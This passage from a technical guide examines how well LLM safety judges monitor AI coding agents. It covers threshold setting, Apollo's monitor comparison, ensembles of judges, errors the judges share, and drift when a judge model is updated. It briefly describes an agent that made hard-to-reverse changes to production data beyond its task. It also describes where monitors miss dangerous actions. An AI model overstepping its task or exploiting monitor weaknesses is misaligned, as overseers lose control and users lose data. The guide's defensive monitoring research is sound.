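A judge's scores depend on its instructions as well as on the action. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of agents at work and a written safety policy, then changed only the policy. Some changes, such as using synonyms or moving an exception to the front, kept the meaning, and three people had to agree that each of these rewrites was equivalent. Another change replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

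LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues measured this with repeated runs and subtracted it from the effect of rewording that keeps the meaning the same. The figures are percentages of verdicts.

| Judge | Changed on identical reruns | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
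| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

An operator who moves from a strict policy to a lenient one clearly needs a new threshold. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the old τ would probably let far more actions through. Weng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the judges understand the policy, but the judges may also change their verdicts too readily. On cases where people gave the same label under both standards, the four smaller judges still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. The operator should also recheck the stored labels, because a stricter policy can make a previously harmless action a violation.

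The effect of equivalent rewording on the false-alarm rate is harder to assess because the study does not give the direction of the changes. If as many harmless actions move above τ as below it, the rate stays the same and τ could stay where it was. But if all of Claude Haiku's extra changes were new alarms on harmless actions, they would be more than twice a 1.6% budget.

Irrelevant additions to the policy did push verdicts toward "unsafe". When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes, the four smaller judges changed 35 verdicts to "unsafe" and 8 to "safe". For GPT-5.4 mini, the counts were 16 and 5 among 200 cases, a net rise of 5.5 percentage points in "unsafe" verdicts. Some of the new "unsafe" verdicts may have been correct, since the sample included many unsafe cases. But an edit that nobody would regard as a change of policy could still use up a small false-alarm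 budget.

The study recorded only "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts, so it shows how often cases crossed the judge's own dividing line but not how far their scores moved. A gate with a strict τ depends on a different part of the scale. An operator also can't assume that a judge that was stable under one policy will be stable under another. With a second base policy, GPT-5.4 mini's extra changes rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

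The safest course is to rerun the judge on the stored harmless actions after every edit to its prompt. For a 1% budget, that takes about 300 judge calls, and no new labels if the policy's meaning is unchanged. The check is also worth repeating on a schedule, because providers can update a model without changing its name. When Weng and colleagues repeated the strict-to-lenient test later, the share of Claude Haiku's verdicts that changed had fallen from 32% to 24%.

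## Apollo's comparison of 16 monitors: combining judges from different providers

An operator can combine answers from several judges instead of trusting one. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges of coding agents. Models from the same provider often made the same mistakes, and averaging answers from different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly.

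### Planted failures in real coding sessions

Apollo, an AI safety organisation, started from transcripts of real coding sessions. An editing model inserted a failure into each one, and a filter removed any that looked implausible. The remaining 2,904 transcripts cover five types of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and broader security problems.

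Each judge received a whole transcript and a scoring guide for one type of failure, but no information about what the editor had inserted or where. It then rated the severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

Apollo's monitors judge transcripts after the fact, so the results apply only indirectly to a gate, which has to decide before an action runs. Even the fastest strong judge took about 20 seconds per transcript. But as with confidence scores, someone has to decide which severity scores trigger an alarm, and Apollo recommends no thresholds.

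The reference severities also came from language models. A pipeline of several models, given information about the inserted failure, scored each transcript, then reviewed and corrected the score. Apollo adjusted the pipeline until it matched the researchers' judgement on 99 of 100 transcripts they checked by hand. Apollo acknowledges that a judge that shares the pipeline's biases will still look better than it is.

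### Rank correlation and mean absolute error

Apollo used two measures. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the order of the judge's scores with the order of the reference scores. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n is the number of transcripts. A ρ of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the judge's score and the reference, in points.

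Suppose five transcripts have reference severities of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a judge scores each one two points too low. The judge ranks them in the right order, so ρ is 1, but the MAE is 2. If an operator wants to flag severities of 7 and above, a threshold of 7 on the judge's scores would catch only one of the two serious cases. A threshold of 5 would catch both and nothing else. A high ρ therefore suggests that a good threshold exists, and if the MAE is also low, the operator can probably take that threshold straight from the scoring guide.

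Opus 4.8 had the highest ρ of any single judge, 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest MAE, 0.90 points. A single judge's ρ varied by up to about 0.15 across failure types, and its MAE by up to about 0.9 points. For most judges, deletions were the easiest failures to score and ignored instructions were the hardest. Apollo has not yet published miss or false-alarm rates, so the study does not show how well any judge would do at a particular threshold.

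### Two cases, seven judges

Apollo describes two transcripts in detail. In the serious one, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran the full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to production data. In the minor one, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. The last column of the table lists the whole-number thresholds that would flag only the serious case, if the monitor flags any score at or above the threshold.

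| Judge | Serious case (reference 8) | Minor case (reference 2) | Thresholds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | 4–5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | 4–5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2–6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | 2–7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6–7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | none |

A threshold of 5 works for Opus 4.8. No threshold works for GPT-5.5, because it gives both cases a 7, and neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can separate equal scores. GPT-5.4 ranks the cases correctly but needs a threshold of 6 or 7, at which Opus 4.8 would miss the serious case, so the two can't share a threshold.

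Two cases chosen to illustrate differences are weak evidence of overall quality. GPT-5.5 had the lowest MAE on the full set, but its average error on these two cases is 3 points, compared with only 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apollo advises against using as a single judge.

### Scoring habits differ within providers too

Claude models often noticed a violation but gave it a low score, especially if the work looked local or internal, or if the agent had only planned the action. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did this least and consistently gave higher scores than the other judges. That fits Yang's remark that a GPT judge escalates more readily than Claude judges. But even these GPT models' scores were at or below the reference on average, so Apollo's results suggest that Claude's scores were too low, not that GPT's were too high.

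Models from the same provider made different scoring errors, so knowing the provider is not enough to choose a threshold. GPT-5.4 Nano attributed worst-case harm to routine actions, while GPT-5.4 Mini detected violations but heavily discounted them. Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave violations high scores regardless of context, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored moderate and severe violations too low. For small models, a high reasoning setting raised ρ by 0.06 to 0.09, so an operator who changes that setting on a small judge should recheck the threshold.

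### Averaging different models

A judge's error has a random part, which changes from call to call, and a systematic part, or bias, which doesn't. Averaging repeated calls to one model reduces only the random part. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that a judge's bias does not shrink with more calls. This bias can be large. In Mouzouni's tests, the single-call judge approved 38% to 94% of incorrect answers.

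Sunkavalli (2026) found a similar result for essay grading in *LLM Judges as Raters*, where 12 models graded student essays several times each. For nine of the models, a single call was enough to give a reproducible score. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's scores were further from a human grader's than a second human's were.

Different models have partly different biases, which can cancel when their scores are averaged. In Apollo's serious case, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 average 6, and in the minor case they average 5, so a threshold of 6 separates the two. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro widens the gap, with averages of 6.0 and 3.7. But an average isn't always better than its best member, since Gemini 3.1 Pro alone separates these cases by 5 points.

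On the full set, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together had a ρ of 0.91 and an MAE of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised ρ to 0.92, while adding Gemini 2.5 Pro instead lowered the MAE to 0.82. The combinations' gains over the best single judges are modest. They would probably be smaller on new transcripts, because Apollo picked the best combinations on the same transcripts it used to score them.

The trio with Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.89 per transcript, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone. Cheap models may offer better value, since Apollo Research found that averaging two of them often beat a single call to an expensive one. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano together cost $0.044 per transcript.

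Averaging three judges also gives the operator a finer scale, with 28 possible values instead of the ten that one judge can return. But the operator still has to set a threshold on the average.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Averaging helps less when judges err on the same cases. Apollo subtracted each judge's score from the reference score and correlated these errors between judges. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. Mistakes in the reference scores would raise the correlations between all judges, because every judge's error would include them, but they would not explain why the correlations are higher within some families.

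If n judges have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

Averaging the scores of two judges with equal error variance halves that variance if their errors are independent, so the typical error falls by 29%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.78, the variance falls by 11% and the typical error by only 6%. A second Claude model would therefore add little to the first if their errors were this closely correlated.

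The same formula gives a panel's equivalent number of independent votes as n/(1 + (n − 1)r). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that its nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine were right on 290 items. If they also gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

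Combining judges from different model families helps, but the benefit is limited because their errors are still correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. As a panel grows, its value approaches 1/r independent votes, where r is the average correlation between judges' errors, so even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.34 would be worth only about three.

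For a gate, the most important shared errors are misses. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and the gate blocks an action if either judge flags it. The gate then misses only the actions that both judges miss, a share of

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

where m is each judge's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Dangerous actions both judges miss |
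|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.34 | 4.1% |
| 0.53 | 5.8% |
| 1 (same misses) | 10.0% |

An operator who assumes the judges err independently would expect a miss rate of 1%, but at the correlation *SynthAVE* found across families, the rate would be about 4%. The product-labelling figures are only illustrations, because the relevant correlation is the one on dangerous actions.

A second judge also raises its own false alarms. If each judge flags 5% of harmless actions, the pair flags between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. The operator could instead lower τ for the first judge until it alone raises as many false alarms as the pair. The second judge is worth adding if the pair catches more attacks than the first judge alone would at that lower τ, but Apollo did not test this.

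### Disagreement as a confidence signal

An operator can treat a wide spread between the judges' scores as low confidence, instead of averaging them. Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 give the serious case scores from 5 to 7 and the minor case scores from 1 to 7. A rule that sends cases to a person when the range exceeds 3 points would accept the verdict on the serious case and send the minor one for review. But 3 is another hand-set threshold, and a new judge could make it wrong.

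A wide spread also does not show why the judges disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a paper on content moderation, points out that they may weigh values differently, lack context or knowledge, react to the prompt's wording, or vary by chance. These causes need different remedies, but the verdicts alone do not show which cause is present. A gate could supply missing context by showing the judges more of the session, but a conflict of values needs a person or a clearer policy.

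*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold from labelled cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system records the average probability of the leading answer and its margin over the runner-up. It then finds the labelled cases with the most similar values and calculates a cautious lower bound on how often the leading answer was right. The system acts if the bound is high enough and otherwise continues the discussion or defers to a person.

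The operator sets a budget β, the maximum share of all cases in which the system may act and be wrong. On the benchmarks where the method acted often enough to be useful, it used 9% to 12% of the budget and handled up to 84% of cases itself, with accuracy of up to about 97% on those cases.

The low use of the budget partly reflects how cautious the bound is. The system compares each case with at most 512 labelled neighbours and subtracts a margin for sampling error of at least

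$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4\times 3/0.03)}{2\times 512}} \approx 0.077$$

Here 4 is the number of rounds, 3 is the number of neighbourhood sizes the system tries, and 0.03 is the permitted chance that the bounds fail. Even if all 512 neighbours were right, the bound could not exceed 0.923. After the other allowances in the budget, the system can act only if β is at least about 12.7%, which is far too loose for a gate on dangerous actions. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how smoothly accuracy varies between similar cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary thresholds, tuned separately for each task, can do about as well.

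### AgentTrust's agreement rule

AgentTrust, whose gate uses a hand-set τ, also has an agreement rule that needs no threshold. The system keeps a memory of past decisions and shows the judge similar ones when it assesses a new action. A wrong decision in memory could mislead the judge repeatedly, so AgentTrust stores a decision only if Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict.

Yang tested the rule on 98 actions whose danger depends on intent. The two judges agreed on 62% of candidate decisions, and the rule raised the share of decisions in memory that were correct from 70% to 97%. If all 98 actions were candidates, about 61 decisions entered the memory, and about two of them were wrong. The rule would then have kept out about 27 of 29 errors, along with about ten correct decisions.

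That is a good result for two models from one family, given how strongly Claude models' errors correlated in Apollo's study. But the sample is small, and with two errors in 61, the true error rate in memory could plausibly be between 0.4% and 11%.

The judge's accuracy on the 98 actions was 70% without a memory, 72% with an unfiltered memory, 79% with a memory of true labels, and 84% with the filtered memory. Yang calls the true-label result a ceiling, so the filtered memory's higher score is probably partly due to chance or to which cases the rule selected.

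The rule's main weakness is that it can't catch mistakes the two judges share. If both scored a violation too low because it happened on an internal system, as Claude models often did in Apollo's study, the wrong verdict would be stored in the memory as if confirmed and could influence later verdicts on similar actions. Pairing Claude with a GPT model might prevent some of these errors, although the pair would probably agree less often. Yang tested only one pair and notes that the rule requires a second judge call for each stored decision.

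The gate could also act only on alarms that both judges raise. This would reduce false alarms without a τ, but it would let through any dangerous action that either judge missed. The operator would have no setting for trading false alarms against missed actions.

### A model that combines other judges' verdicts

Averaging and voting don't use the judges' explanations. In LLM-as-a-Fuser, Tian and colleagues have one model, the fuser, read the original question and answers along with the other judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations. The fuser then returns its own verdict and confidence. They tested 12 models as fusers on the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench.

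| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 77.4% | 11.8% |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8% |
| Vote weighted by confidence and entropy | 81.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 76.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as fuser | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% | 44.1% |

The best fuser outperformed every voting method. When they overruled the majority, Qwen3-235B was right 34 times and wrong 12 times, while GPT-4o was right 6 times and wrong 112 times. A good judge was not necessarily a good fuser. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as accurate as Qwen3-235B as a single judge but much worse at combining verdicts. An operator therefore has to test a fuser on labelled cases before relying on it.

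A result in the paper's appendix weakens the case for the whole ensemble. Taking the majority answer from ten calls to DeepSeek-R1 gave 85.4% accuracy and an ECE of 7.2%. This single-model method got only three fewer verdicts right than the best fuser, out of 350 pairs. Apollo's finding that different models beat repeated calls may not hold for every judge and task, especially if the panel includes weak models. Mistral-Nemo, for example, was right on only about 20% of the pairs when it judged alone.

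The fuser's confidence is also a number that one model outputs. An operator who gates on it still needs a threshold, and replacing the fuser could make that threshold wrong.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines score ranges from three judges. Each range is meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. The method takes weighted averages of the lower ends and of the upper ends, then widens the resulting range using a separate set of labelled cases. It needs token probabilities, which limited the choice of judges.

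The published results show little benefit from combining the judges. The combined ranges were about as wide as the three judges' individual ranges were on average, and they contained the human rating about as often. With one underlying method on four sets of reasoning problems, the combined ranges contained the rating only 71% to 79% of the time. The final widening step should have guaranteed about 90% on average, so these results are inconsistent with the described procedure. Rounding the ranges to whole ratings raised the figures to between 83% and 86%, still below the 90% target.

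### When a provider updates the judge

Several studies from 2026 show that a new version of a judge can invalidate a threshold set for the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift in average score, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, was 19 points.

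Such differences matter most at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that updating a judge can also change how it ranks cases or make its scores nearly useless. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight judges rate the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so adding a fixed amount to one version's scores could not align the two.

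Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, which makes it almost as useless as judge C in the ten-action example. Of the proposals that version 3.1 ranked in the top 30%, 59% were no longer there under version 3.2. The new version still wrote specific, sensible explanations for each proposal, so an operator who read only the explanations might not notice the fault. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the fault did not appear when the same model reviewed code.

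The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was more ordinary. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on a small test set and by 0.73 on a larger pool. In that pool, the two versions put 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off, so a gate that kept its old τ would behave very differently after such an update. Recalibrating the scores reduced the disagreement to 19%. The remaining disagreements are not necessarily errors by the new model.

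Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before any switch. The operator runs both versions on a fixed set of labelled cases and makes three checks in order:

1. If more than half of the new scores have the same value, or the new judge barely separates good cases from bad, do not use it.
2. If the two versions order the cases less consistently than each version does when rerun, score the cases again with the new judge or keep the old one.
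3. If only the level of the scores has moved, and more than 10% of cases have crossed the threshold, recalibrate.

Zhang and Yang set the limits in these checks by hand after seeing some of their data. The test's diagnoses of two later changes, including the one to GPT-5.5, were sensible. For a gate, the fixed set would need both dangerous and harmless actions, and enough cases near τ to reveal a change there.

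A smaller check can detect large shifts. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays would catch four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. But this check measures only the average score, and a gate with a strict τ depends on the few highest scores.

A judge can also change without any action by the operator. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge changed its labels on the same answers within a day. A Claude judge that rescored those 150 answers matched its earlier labels on 95.3% of the main yes-or-no decisions. The researchers then fixed the Gemini judge to one version and rescored the affected comparisons. Operators may not be able to keep using a fixed version, since Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through Sunkavalli's study.

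An unnoticed update to the judge can be mistaken for a change in the agent. If alarms fall by half, the agent may have become safer, or the judge may have become more lenient. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a statistical method for telling the two apart, using both a replacement judge model and a stricter scoring prompt. A simpler check is to rescore stored actions, as one would after editing the prompt. The actions haven't changed, so any consistent shift in their scores must come from the judge.

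Averaging reduces the effect of an update to one judge. If one of three judges starts scoring 2 points higher, the average rises by only 0.67. But three providers update their models on separate schedules, and each update can change both the average and the usual level of disagreement. The operator has to recheck the thresholds on both whenever any judge changes.
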